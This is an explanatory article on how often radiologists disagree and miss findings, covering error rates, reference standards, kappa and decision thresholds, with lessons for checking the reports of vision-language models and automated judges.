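# Radiology's record of reader disagreement and the oversight of multimodal AI

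## How a medical image is read and checked

Radiology is the medical specialty that diagnoses disease from pictures of the inside of the body. The pictures include X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements. An estimate from the mid-2010s put the world total at about a billion examinations a year. Radiologists, physicians with specialist training in medical imaging, interpret most of them and write a report on each. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, calls these reports opinions reached by weighing evidence and warns that patients and referring doctors should not expect them to be definitive.

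The images stay in an archive, so another radiologist can read them again years later. As Brady notes, most other medical decisions leave no comparable record to review. Since the 1940s radiologists have used archived images to measure how often they disagree, and more recently they have tested computers as readers alongside people. Anyone supervising an AI model that describes images can use the results. A *reader* here is a person or AI system that looks at an image and reports what it shows. A *finding* is one thing a reader reports in an image, such as a fracture or a nodule (a small rounded spot in the lung).

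### From the request to the signed report

A chest X-ray starts with an order from a doctor, who may want to know whether a patient with a cough and a fever has pneumonia. The doctor and the radiologist usually work apart, and *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* describes the order as a form of communication between them. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, recommends that the order include the relevant symptoms and suggests adding a specific question. It is less clear how much this context improves the reading. Brady cites a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read a mixture of normal and abnormal X-rays twice, five months apart. Their mean accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. They always had the information on the second reading, so practice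 may account for part of this small gain.

A technologist takes the image and checks it before anyone interprets it. According to *AAPM task group report 305*, guidance from American medical physicists, the technologist checks that the right anatomy is in the frame, that the positioning and markers are correct, and that there are no artifacts that could mislead. The technologist can reject an image that fails. An acceptable image goes to the hospital's picture archive, and software places it on a radiologist's worklist according to the department's rules and the radiologist's specialty (Mun, Wong and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*). *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* notes that other clinicians can also open images through links in the patient's electronic record.

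The radiologist examines the new image, compares it with any earlier ones and dictates a report, which voice-recognition software turns into text. The body of the report describes the findings, and a closing "impression" interprets them, giving a specific diagnosis if possible or a list of candidates if not, and sometimes recommending another test. The radiologist then proofreads and signs the report. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) cautions that voice recognition makes mistakes and that departments need a way to catch them. It also discourages one radiologist from signing what another dictated. In urgent cases a preliminary report goes out first, often prepared without earlier images, and if the final version differs in a way that could affect treatment, the radiologist has to tell the treating doctor.

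### Seeing, interpreting and deciding

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a faint shadow near the base of the right lung. The radiologist has to notice it, work out what it is (a nodule, a patch of infection or overlapping blood vessels) and decide whether to report it. If the report omits the shadow, readers can't tell from it which of these steps failed.

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, they landed briefly and moved on. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at the nodule for a long time, or came back to it, and still did not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the conventional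 cutoff between brief and long looks in this line of work as 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. Failure to look at the nodule cannot explain the misses in the last group, but a long look does not prove that the clinician recognised anything.

Disagreements between readers divide in much the same way. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of American radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. Disputes over fractures were about detection, and readers who had missed a broken rib typically accepted it quickly once a colleague pointed it out. With hazy patches in the lung, readers mostly saw the same patch but disagreed about its cause, such as infection or fluid. With an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs (edema), they disagreed about how much enlargement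 or fluid was enough to count. Disagreements over nodules involved all of these problems at once. Discussion helped more in some cases than in others. One reader persuaded two colleagues by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, but repeated discussion did not settle a dispute about edema.

How much is enough is a matter of the reader's *decision threshold*, that is, how suspicious an image must look before the reader calls it abnormal. A little arithmetic shows what goes into it. Let *p* be the probability, in the reader's judgement, that the patient has the disease. Let *M* be the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Calling the image normal carries an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and calling it abnormal carries one of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The reader does less expected harm by calling the image abnormal whenever

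*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a radiologist considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a possible cancer is a 10% chance. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Two radiologists using these different thresholds would issue opposite reports on the same image even if both put the chance of cancer at 20%. Because they disagree about how bad each error is, a sharper image would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

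Radiologists' actual thresholds seem to reflect how serious they consider each kind of error. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, fitted an economic model to radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses. Their estimates suggest that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false diagnosis, and that less-skilled radiologists respond by setting lower thresholds. In the model, this is a sensible way to cope with limited skill, and policies that improved skill did better than a uniform rule. The researchers inferred the radiologists' views of these errors from their diagnoses rather than asking them directly.

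### Counting the errors

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly abnormal cases that a reader calls abnormal. *Specificity* is the share of truly normal cases that the reader calls normal. A reader who lowers the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down with no change in skill. Software makes the trade explicit: *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* evaluates a single chest X-ray system in two operating modes, one that favours sensitivity and one that favours specificity. In screening, where healthy people have images taken to look for early disease, the usual consequence of an abnormal reading is a *recall*, which means calling the person back for more tests. (Machine-learning researchers use "recall" as another word for sensitivity. Here it always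 has the screening sense.)

A single error rate can hide how often a reader misses disease. L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist whose studies from 1949 onward drew the profession's attention to its own mistakes, gave the standard illustration in 1959. Of 100 films, 10 are abnormal and 90 normal. A reader misses three of the abnormal films and overcalls two of the normal ones, meaning he reads them as abnormal. His error rate is 5%. But the purpose of reading the films was to find the people with disease, and he missed 30% of them. His sensitivity is 70% and his specificity about 98%. Someone who called every film normal without looking would have an error rate of 10%, only twice as high, and would find nobody with disease. Garland also added the miss rate to the overcall rate to get a combined error of about 32%, but the two rates have different denominators, so their sum is not a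 share of any group of films. The choice of denominator largely explains how Brady can cite an error rate of 3–5% for everyday practice and one averaging 30% for retrospective studies.

Rare findings also cause difficulty, because even an accurate system can raise many false alarms for each correct one. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a product that checks each X-ray for seven findings. Of 940 patients, 21 had a visible pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The system detected it with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. That means about 19 correct alarms (90% of 21) and 18 false ones (2% of the other 919 patients), so nearly half of the alarms were wrong. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the same system at the same threshold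 setting had a sensitivity of only 64%. A reader's accuracy therefore means little unless the report names the finding and says how common it is.

### Where the right answer comes from

All of these figures depend on knowing which images are truly abnormal. The *reference standard* is the answer a reading is scored against. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the American regulator's guidance on testing detection software, lists its possible bases: the output of another device, an established test such as a biopsy, later imaging, a later examination of another kind, or the interpretation of reviewing clinicians. For most purposes, these can be grouped into tissue, follow-up (including a better scan) and expert opinion.

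Tissue is the most convincing evidence of whether an image was read correctly. In the study by Basar and colleagues, a 69-year-old woman had a chest X-ray at a routine check-up. The AI system marked a nodule, CT showed it too, and a biopsy confirmed lung cancer. Few images are ever checked against tissue, and Brady says that pathological proof is not commonly used to decide whether a radiologist made an error. Doctors also have little reason to take tissue from people whose images look normal. A study that includes only patients with tissue proof therefore leaves out most of the apparently healthy ones, a distortion the FDA calls verification bias.

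Follow-up checks a reading against what happens later or against a better imaging test. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* used a strict standard of this kind. To count as pneumonia, an X-ray needed a positive reading from a radiologist at the time, treatment with antibiotics, improvement on a later image within seven days of treatment, and clinical recovery. To count as normal, it needed a negative reading at the time, a clear CT within a day, and no antibiotics. The test set had 50 X-rays, 20 positive and 30 negative. The labels are probably very reliable. But both definitions require the original radiologist to have been right, so the test set excluded every pneumonia that the radiologist missed and every false alarm, which are the images on which a second reader would have been most useful.

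Basar and colleagues argue that CT does not automatically provide the correct answer for a chest X-ray, because it reveals abnormalities that no one could reasonably see on the X-ray. Every patient in their study had a CT scan, which they used to establish that an abnormality existed, but they still relied on radiologists to judge whether it was also visible on the X-ray. Only visible abnormalities counted as positive in the main analysis. The radiologists made these judgements by consensus, so the researchers could not calculate how often independent readers would have agreed about visibility.

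For many findings, the only available check is expert judgment. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) observe in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers commonly use a panel of experts instead. Some panels can consult evidence beyond the image. In the lung cancer trial reported in *Diagnostic accuracy of whole-body MRI versus standard imaging pathways for metastatic disease*, each panel had access to biopsies, surgical findings and 12 months of the patient's later history. Other panels have only the image. Duggan and colleagues point out that the reading of a chest X-ray is often the only available source of an answer. In their own study, readings alone determined whether an image showed edema, an enlarged heart, a hazy patch, a nodule, a fracture or a pneumothorax, although another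 test could in principle have checked most of these findings.

Some findings are defined by how an image looks, so no other test can check them directly. Examples include whether an abnormality is visible on a given X-ray and the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which rates knee arthritis from 0 to 4 by how the joint looks on an X-ray, with grade 1 for doubtful cases. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that the published grades for some knee images conflicted with both an AI model and a group of non-expert annotators. The researchers had a radiologist and two residents regrade the images. They named the result the "Platinum Standard", but conceded that it was "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement". Methods for producing a panel's answer vary considerably, according to the review *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy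 studies*.

An image is a *contested case* when qualified readers still disagree about it and no independent test has settled the answer. Brady prefers to call many such disagreements "discrepancies" rather than "errors", because "error" implies a correct answer that is beyond dispute.

### Models, judges and their overseers

A *vision-language model* is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a common design, one neural network converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these and the user's question to generate an answer, one word or part of a word at a time. The product that Basar and colleagues tested instead gives a yes or no for each of seven findings at a fixed threshold and draws a box around whatever it detects. A vision-language model can write a whole report, with no fixed list of findings and usually no threshold that a user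 can inspect. The report may mention the faint shadow, describe it in uncertain terms or omit it, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model failed to detect the shadow or treated it as unimportant. The text may even depend little on the image, since a fluent description of a typical chest will fit many patients. *Grounding* is the degree to which an answer depends on what is in the image.

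An *automated judge* is an AI model that scores another model's answer, with or without seeing the image. Developers use such judges because radiologists cannot grade many thousands of machine-written reports by hand. *Ran Score* (2026) presents one for radiology reports. For the reference answers, six chest radiologists independently labelled 450 reports from a list of 21 labels, and a label became final when at least four of them agreed. Because they labelled the text of the reports, a mistake the original radiologist made in reading the X-ray would pass into the reference answer. The researchers also excluded uncertain cases, which is defensible for a first test of a scoring method, but the results therefore reveal little about how the judge would behave on contested cases.

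Here, *oversight* of multimodal AI systems means checking and correcting their outputs and deciding when a system may be used. Radiology departments already do something similar with human work when radiologists proofread drafts, correct preliminary reports or review colleagues' performance. The American College of Radiology counts a non-physician's draft as an interpretation, even if only a radiologist will see it. The College wrote that rule for people, but a radiologist who edits a model's draft also starts from an interpretation they did not make.

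Each of these tasks is fairly straightforward when a biopsy result is on file. When radiologists disagree about an image, one who corrects the model's draft may be replacing one defensible opinion with another, and a colleague might have left the draft alone. A test of whether the system is good enough to use will also depend on who sat on the panel.

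## How often readers disagree, and why

During the Second World War the number of chest X-rays rose rapidly, and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which kind of film was best for finding tuberculosis. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) explains that the choice mattered because mass surveys usually relied on a single miniature film of each person. The team that compared the formats reported in 1947 that it had found little difference between the films but a great deal of disagreement among the people reading them.

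### The tuberculosis films

*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes a study in which technicians took four chest images of everyone at one veterans' institution, about 1,200 people. The images were a standard 14-by-17-inch celluloid film, a paper negative of the same size and two smaller formats. Five radiologists and chest specialists met beforehand to agree on terms, then read all four sets independently. Two to three months after finishing, they read the celluloid films again.

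On the same 1,256 celluloid films, one reader saw signs of tuberculosis in fewer than 60 and another in 100. A single reader's inconsistency can also distort a comparison of film formats. Taking the celluloid readings of a reader identified only as N as correct, N missed 24% of the positive cases on paper and 27% and 30% on the two small formats. But N's first reading of the celluloid films also missed 22% of the cases that N called positive on the second reading, so most of the apparent weakness of the cheaper formats was due to N's own inconsistency.

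To avoid relying on any single film or reader, Yerushalmy combined 20 readings of each person (five readers, four formats) and counted anyone with 11 or more positive readings as positive. By this rule 62 people were positive, and readers found them about equally well in all four formats. Of the 262 people with at least one positive reading, only 21 were read as positive all 20 times.

A simple model fits the positive cases fairly well. In this model, the disease was so plain in 21 people that nobody missed it, and each reading of the other 41 had a 28% chance of missing it. Two readers would then disagree on a harder case about 40% of the time, and all five would catch the disease on a given film only about 20% of the time. With so few cases, the statistical test could have ruled out only a badly wrong model. The model also leaves out false alarms, so it can't fully explain why one reader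 called so many more films positive than another.

Lysen reports that the findings astonished the editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, who wrote that people had tended to treat radiology as an exact science. Weber (1947), who ran the federal tuberculosis control division, noted "a dissent not unrelated to apprehension" in *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques*, an editorial printed with Yerushalmy's paper. Weber thought the problem could be fixed and passed on a suggestion that two people read every survey film independently. Weber also pointed out that most of the abnormalities in these surveys were small and subtle, and that X-rays show almost all gross disease.

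Garland's follow-up in 1949 confirmed the pattern, and researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands soon repeated the work. In south Wales, readers disagreed about which coal miners had lung disease severe enough to qualify for compensation. Many radiologists refused to believe the statistics until they had tested themselves. Lysen adds that studies from the same decades found similar inconsistency among doctors who took patients' histories or counted red blood cells.

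In a later summary of this work, Lysen writes that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from themselves in about 20%. These percentages make sense only as shares of a much smaller group than all 1,256 films, such as the films that someone had called positive. If one reader called 60 films positive and another called 100, they could differ on at most 160 films, or 13% of the total, even if they had no positive film in common.

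### The same scan, read again

Better machines and longer training have not made the problem go away. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation* (Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues, 2010), three experienced abdominal radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read scans from their own department without seeing the original reports. Each radiologist re-read 60 of the study's 90 scans, 30 that they had reported themselves and 30 that a colleague had reported.

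Brady gives the rate of major discrepancies as 26% with colleagues' reports and 32% with the radiologists' own. Bruno (2017), in *256 Shades of gray*, reverses the order, giving more than 30% with colleagues' reports and more than 25% with their own. Each rate comes from 90 re-readings, so chance could easily produce a gap of six points. In both accounts, these specialists contradicted their own earlier reports about as often as they contradicted each other's.

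We would expect this if the disagreement came mostly from chance variation within each reader. Suppose every radiologist has the same probability *P* of reporting a particular finding on a particular scan. Two radiologists then disagree with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*), and so do two readings by the same radiologist. That probability is about 10% when *P* is 0.95 and 50% when *P* is 0.5. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (2022) uses a model in which all experts are alike in this way, but acknowledges that real experts probably aren't.

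*Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (2022) reports that radiologists were more consistent with themselves than with one another, on both artificial and realistic images. Some of their disagreement seems to have come from stable habits of perception that differed from one radiologist to the next. The experiment involved few radiologists and a narrow perceptual task. A full CT report involves many more decisions, and some of these may vary from day to day even in a radiologist with very stable perception.

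Bruno, like Brady, does not treat disagreement as proof of a mistake. In one of his examples, a CT scan shows an abnormal stretch of bowel that could result from poor blood supply, infection or inflammatory bowel disease, which differ widely in cause and treatment. Two radiologists who favour different diagnoses may both be reasoning well. If their reports contradict each other, though, at least one report is wrong about the patient, and a doctor who acts on it may give the wrong treatment. Bruno's argument is therefore more useful for judging radiologists than for deciding whether to rely on their reports.

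### Why the published rates differ so much

The everyday error rate of 3–5% is far below the experimental rates near 30%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. Garland's error rate rose from 5% to 30% when he divided by the number of abnormal films instead of all films. That can't explain the 2010 result, because Abujudeh and colleagues used all the re-read scans as their denominator. Other studies of abdominal CT suggest additional causes.

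The lowest rate comes from counting only mistakes noticed during routine work. Rosenkrantz and Bansal (2016) searched almost seven years of reports for the word "addendum" and found corrections of diagnostic errors in about 0.5% (*Diagnostic errors in abdominopelvic CT interpretation*). Rates are higher when someone deliberately looks again. Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues audited scans from British hospitals and found major discrepancies in 3.1% of provisional reports by hospital consultants, 4.6% of those by trainees and 8.7% of those by off-site reporting services (*The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT*). In a 2016 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?*, surgeons judged that a second radiologist had made clinically important changes to 14% of 1,071 reports.

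Discrepancy rates also depend on which patients are scanned. In the British audit, off-site services had a major discrepancy rate of 5.2% for patients who did not go on to surgery and 12.7% for those who did. For trainees, the rates were 2.8% and 6.3%. Patients who need surgery probably have more disease on their scans, so there is more for a radiologist to miss. The range is wider still when specialists re-read selected cases. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (2018) found discrepancy rates from about 12% to 50% in such studies of abdominal imaging, most of which looked at patients with a particular condition such as cancer.

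A study's discrepancy rate can more than double depending on how it defines a discrepancy. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (2024) compared trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans with the consultants' final versions. The two versions differed in 14% of all cases, but only 6% of all cases had a major discrepancy. Hindsight also raises the count. Brady cites a 1993 study of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know the outcome identified cancer on 41% of the mammograms, compared with 75% for reviewers who did.

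An abdominal scan also gives readers many separate things to disagree about, since it covers the liver, bowel, kidneys and other structures. If two readers assess ten findings and have an independent 3% chance of disagreeing on each, they will disagree on at least one in 26% of scans (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The same two readers could truthfully report a disagreement rate of 3% per finding or 26% per scan.

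The low and high rates can both be right because they measure different things. An everyday rate covers the serious problems found by checking a workload full of normal and easy cases. An experimental rate usually comes from harder cases, a blind second reading, a broader definition of disagreement or some mixture of these. The British consultants' rate of 3.1% contradicts Bruno's claim that no measured error rate has ever been below 4%. Bruno also estimates that a US radiologist makes about 19 errors a year, based on reports of patient harm, or nearly 700, based on measured error rates. He concludes that most errors go unnoticed or do no harm, which seems likely, although both estimates are very rough. If so, a supervisor who waits for complaints about a model's reports will learn about only a small part of its mistakes.

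### Agreement beyond chance

Even a fair comparison on the same images can mislead if it uses the raw percentage of agreement. Two readers who call nearly everything normal will agree on most images without looking at them. *Kappa* is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of images on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each calls an image abnormal. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

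In a hypothetical example, two pairs of readers each read 100 images, and each pair agrees on 90. Each reader in the first pair calls 10 images abnormal, while each reader in the second calls 50 abnormal.

| | Each calls 10 abnormal | Each calls 50 abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Both say abnormal | 5 | 45 |
| Both say normal | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
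| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

For the pair on the left, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. For the pair on the right, chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. The gap reflects a real difference in how often the readers agree on abnormal images. When one reader on the left calls an image abnormal, the other agrees only half the time, compared with 90% of the time on the right.

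A weakness of kappa is that it changes with how common the disease is, even if the readers do not change. Two readers who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and make their errors independently will agree on 82% of images whatever the prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the patients have the disease, but 0.25 if 5% have it. A study of hospital patients and a study of healthy volunteers could therefore report very different kappas for the same two readers. Publishing the full table of counts is safer, because anyone can then calculate agreement on the abnormal images separately.

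Kappa is also limited when one reader calls images abnormal more readily than another. If one reader calls 60 of 1,256 films positive and another calls 100, close to the extremes in the tuberculosis study, their kappa cannot exceed about 0.73, even if the second reader's 100 include all 60 of the first reader's. Kappa also does not measure accuracy, since two readers who miss the same abnormalities can have a high kappa. When a developer reports a vision-language model's kappa with a radiologist, the most useful comparison is the kappa between two radiologists on the same images.

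### Equal skill, different thresholds

Lee Lusted, a radiology trainee who had volunteered as a reader in one of Garland and Yerushalmy's studies, later helped develop a formal theory of diagnosis as decision-making. By the end of the 1960s, according to Lysen, radiology researchers were borrowing a model from signal detection theory that distinguishes between how well a reader can tell abnormal images from normal ones and how readily the reader reports an abnormality.

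The model expresses a reader's suspicion about each image as a single number. Measured in standard deviations, these numbers form a bell curve centred on 0 for normal images and another of the same width centred on 2 for abnormal images. The distance between the centres, called the separation, represents the reader's skill. The curves overlap, so some normal images look more suspicious than some abnormal ones. The reader's decision threshold is a point on the same scale.

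Two readers with the same separation of 2 may set different thresholds. One sets the threshold at 0.5 and has a sensitivity of 93%, with false alarms on 31% of normal images. The other sets it at 1.5 and has a sensitivity of 69%, with false alarms on 7%. Even if both readers find each image equally suspicious, they will disagree whenever that suspicion falls between 0.5 and 1.5, which happens with 24% of both abnormal and normal images. If a tenth of the images are abnormal, the lower threshold suits someone who considers a miss about 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and the higher one suits someone who considers it about three times as bad.

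Inconsistency alone can produce a similar amount of disagreement. If both readers have a threshold of 1 but their suspicions vary independently among images of the same kind, they disagree on 27% of the images. The overall rate therefore reveals little about the cause, but the direction of the disagreements reveals more. If only the thresholds differ, the same reader says "abnormal" in every dispute. If the thresholds are equal and the readers are merely inconsistent, each says it in about half of the disputes. Other causes can also make the disagreements lopsided. For example, a reader prone to *satisfaction of search*, which means failing to report one abnormality after finding another, will tend to be the one who leaves things out.

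Someone supervising a vision-language model can make the same count. If, in nearly every disagreement, the model reports a finding and the radiologist does not, the model may have a lower threshold for reporting, or it may be reporting findings that aren't there. Only a comparison with a reference standard could distinguish the two explanations.

In the model, as a reader lowers the threshold for calling an image abnormal, sensitivity and false alarms rise together along a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers of equal skill share one curve, so the model makes a testable prediction that those among them who call more images abnormal will miss less disease.

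### Separating skill from threshold

Chan and colleagues found instead that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it. They studied 4.67 million chest X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 in the emergency rooms of the same veterans' health system that the 1947 films came from. They counted a miss when a patient went home with a negative diagnosis, came back within 10 days and turned out to have pneumonia, according to *Missed diagnoses*, an account from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

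In most hospital data, this pattern would prove little, because some radiologists may get sicker patients and so both diagnose and miss more cases. These hospitals assigned cases to radiologists more or less at random, so over enough cases, each radiologist's patients should include about the same share with pneumonia. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients have the disease. Radiologist A diagnoses 8 and misses 4, so A has found 6 true cases and raised 2 false alarms. Radiologist B diagnoses 12 and misses 5, so B has found 5 true cases and raised 7 false alarms. B misses more cases and also raises more false alarms, which a different threshold on a shared curve could not explain.

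B would still come out worse if the true number of cases were 8 or 12, as long as it was the same for both radiologists. This is useful because nobody knows the true number. A patient who takes antibiotics for pneumonia and recovers may never have had it, so the records don't clearly show which diagnoses were false alarms.

Skill accounted for 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia and 78% of the variation in how often they missed it. Random assignment alone cannot produce these percentages. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* notes that the researchers had to estimate a model under additional assumptions about how a radiologist's skill and preferences combine to produce a diagnosis. The measure of misses is also imperfect, because some patients who came back may have developed pneumonia after the first X-ray, and others with pneumonia may have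 gone to a different hospital or recovered at home. These errors would barely change how radiologists rank if they affected every radiologist's patients equally. The finding that skill varies therefore seems more secure than the exact figure of 39%.

The most skilled radiologists tended to be older and more experienced. They took longer over their reports and wrote shorter ones.

### When a uniform rule does harm

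If one radiologist diagnosed far more pneumonia than another, a hospital might tell both to aim for the same rate. The two-curve model shows how this could backfire. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The more skilled radiologist has a separation of 2, and the less skilled one has a separation of 1. Each sets the threshold that minimizes expected harm given their own skill. The last column gives the total harm, counting one false alarm as one unit.

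| | Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled radiologist | 227 | 16 | 143 | about 290 |
| Less skilled radiologist | 347 | 31 | 278 | about 560 |
| Less skilled, held to 227 diagnoses | 227 | 45 | 172 | about 580 |
| Less skilled, after training raises separation to 1.5 | 281 | 23 | 204 | about 410 |

The top two rows reproduce the pattern in the veterans' data, although both radiologists agree on how bad each type of error is. The less skilled radiologist has more doubt about what the images show and so diagnoses more patients, but still misses more cases. Forcing that radiologist to diagnose at the skilled colleague's rate removes about 100 false alarms but adds 14 missed cases, which slightly increases total harm. Training that radiologist does much more good than imposing the lower rate.

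A common rule does help when readers are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds. If the two readers with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 worked on these same 1,000 patients, each would do about 340 units of harm, and moving both to a threshold of 1 would cut that to about 290 each. Before telling reviewers of AI-written reports to flag the same share of cases, a supervisor would need to know whether they differ in skill or only in threshold. To find out, the supervisor would need some measure of what each reviewer misses, as well as their flagging rates.

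## Why visible abnormalities are missed

In the eye-tracking experiment by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, the clinicians' eyes landed on about 70% of the nodules they failed to report. Later studies suggest that radiologists miss more when an image contains a second abnormality or when disease is rare, although the results conflict on how this happens. Long reading sessions do much less harm than psychologists expected, at least in English breast screening.

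### After the first finding

Satisfaction of search is named after the usual explanation for it in the 1960s, that a radiologist who had found one abnormality and made sense of the image felt satisfied and stopped looking. Nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years, according to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

Counts from ordinary cases seem to show that finding one abnormality makes readers much more likely to miss others. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) cites a study of bone X-rays with several findings each, in which readers found about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. Some of this gap would appear even if finding one abnormality had no effect on finding another. If an X-ray shows two fractures and a reader has an independent 53% chance of noticing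 each, the reader will find at least one fracture on 78% of such X-rays and both on only 28%. The fracture a reader finds first also tends to be easier to see, which would widen the gap.

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) showed readers the same abnormality in two versions of the same chest film. One was the original, and the other had a simulated lung nodule added well away from the real abnormality. They ignored what readers said about the nodule and scored only the real abnormality. They measured the area under each reader's ROC curve, which is the chance that the reader finds a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one. This area does not depend on where the reader sets the decision threshold. On average, it was significantly smaller when the nodule was present.

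Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* and found that they spent the same total time on films with two abnormalities, one or none, which suggests that finding a nodule did not make them stop early. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, readers found the nodule at 18 seconds and the real abnormality at 25, so they kept looking for almost half a minute after finding the nodule. However, the timing method required interrupting readers to record each discovery, which made them less accurate.

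*Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) found no sign that adding a nodule to a chest film drew radiologists' eyes away from the real abnormalities, though the experiment included only nine of these. Berbaum's group tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists as they read ten films with and without an added nodule. When the radiologists missed a real abnormality, they had looked at it for an average of 7.80 seconds with the nodule present and 7.45 seconds without it. Both averages are more than ten times the usual cutoff for a long look.

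Most of this work used film. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 64 digital chest images and 20 radiologists in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, and got a different result. Adding a nodule had no measurable effect on accuracy or inspection time, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. When the researchers reanalysed their older data, they found a similar reluctance alongside the loss of accuracy they had already reported. They could not explain why that loss was absent from the newer study.

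Separating these two effects requires counting false alarms as well as missed findings. In the two-curve model, a reader with a separation of 2 and a threshold of 1 has a sensitivity of 84% and raises false alarms on 16% of normal images. If the nodule makes the reader more cautious, raising the threshold to 1.3, sensitivity falls to 76% and false alarms fall to 10%. If the nodule instead makes the reader worse at recognising disease, reducing the separation to 1.7 with the threshold unchanged, sensitivity also falls to 76%, but false alarms remain at 16%.

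### Competing explanations

The timing and gaze studies persuaded many researchers that stopping early was a minor cause at most. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, argue that the older studies measured the wrong thing, because total inspection time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first abnormality. The total can therefore stay the same even if the reader spends less time searching for others. They point to a 2013 study of chest CT, also by Berbaum's group, in which an added nodule did not significantly change total time. The readers, most of them still in training, spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and about 12 seconds less on the rest.

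Hollingworth and colleagues tested the idea by hiding faint faces in photographs of forests. Sixty people without medical training found 58% of the hard-to-see faces when the scene had no other face, but 48% when it also had an easy one. When they missed a hard face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face, not counting the time they took to report the easy one. People who stopped sooner after finding a face tended to show a larger drop in detection of the hard ones, though the correlation was modest (−0.32).

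Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version showed the same pattern, finding 69% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an easy one. They were looking for faces, though, and were allowed an average of 30 seconds per scene, and a programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting reporting time. The experiment makes it plausible that radiologists under time pressure sometimes stop searching too soon, but it does not explain why the radiologists in the 1998 study missed abnormalities they had looked at for more than seven seconds.

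Another possibility is that the first finding captures the reader's attention, or leads the reader to look for more of the same. The extra 9 seconds on the CT slices with the nodule are consistent with capture, but the gaze times from chest films are not. The evidence on whether readers look for more of the same is mixed. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, in which people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first, but still missed some that were identical to it.

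In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (2023), Adamo's group found that a second lesion's similarity to the first affected whether students found it, but not whether people with experience of breast imaging did. Both groups found 52% of lesions that were alone in the image and 30% of second lesions that were of the same kind as the first. The experienced group also found about 30% of second lesions that were of a different kind. Overall, the experienced group did no better than the students, which suggests that the artificial images made little use of their training.

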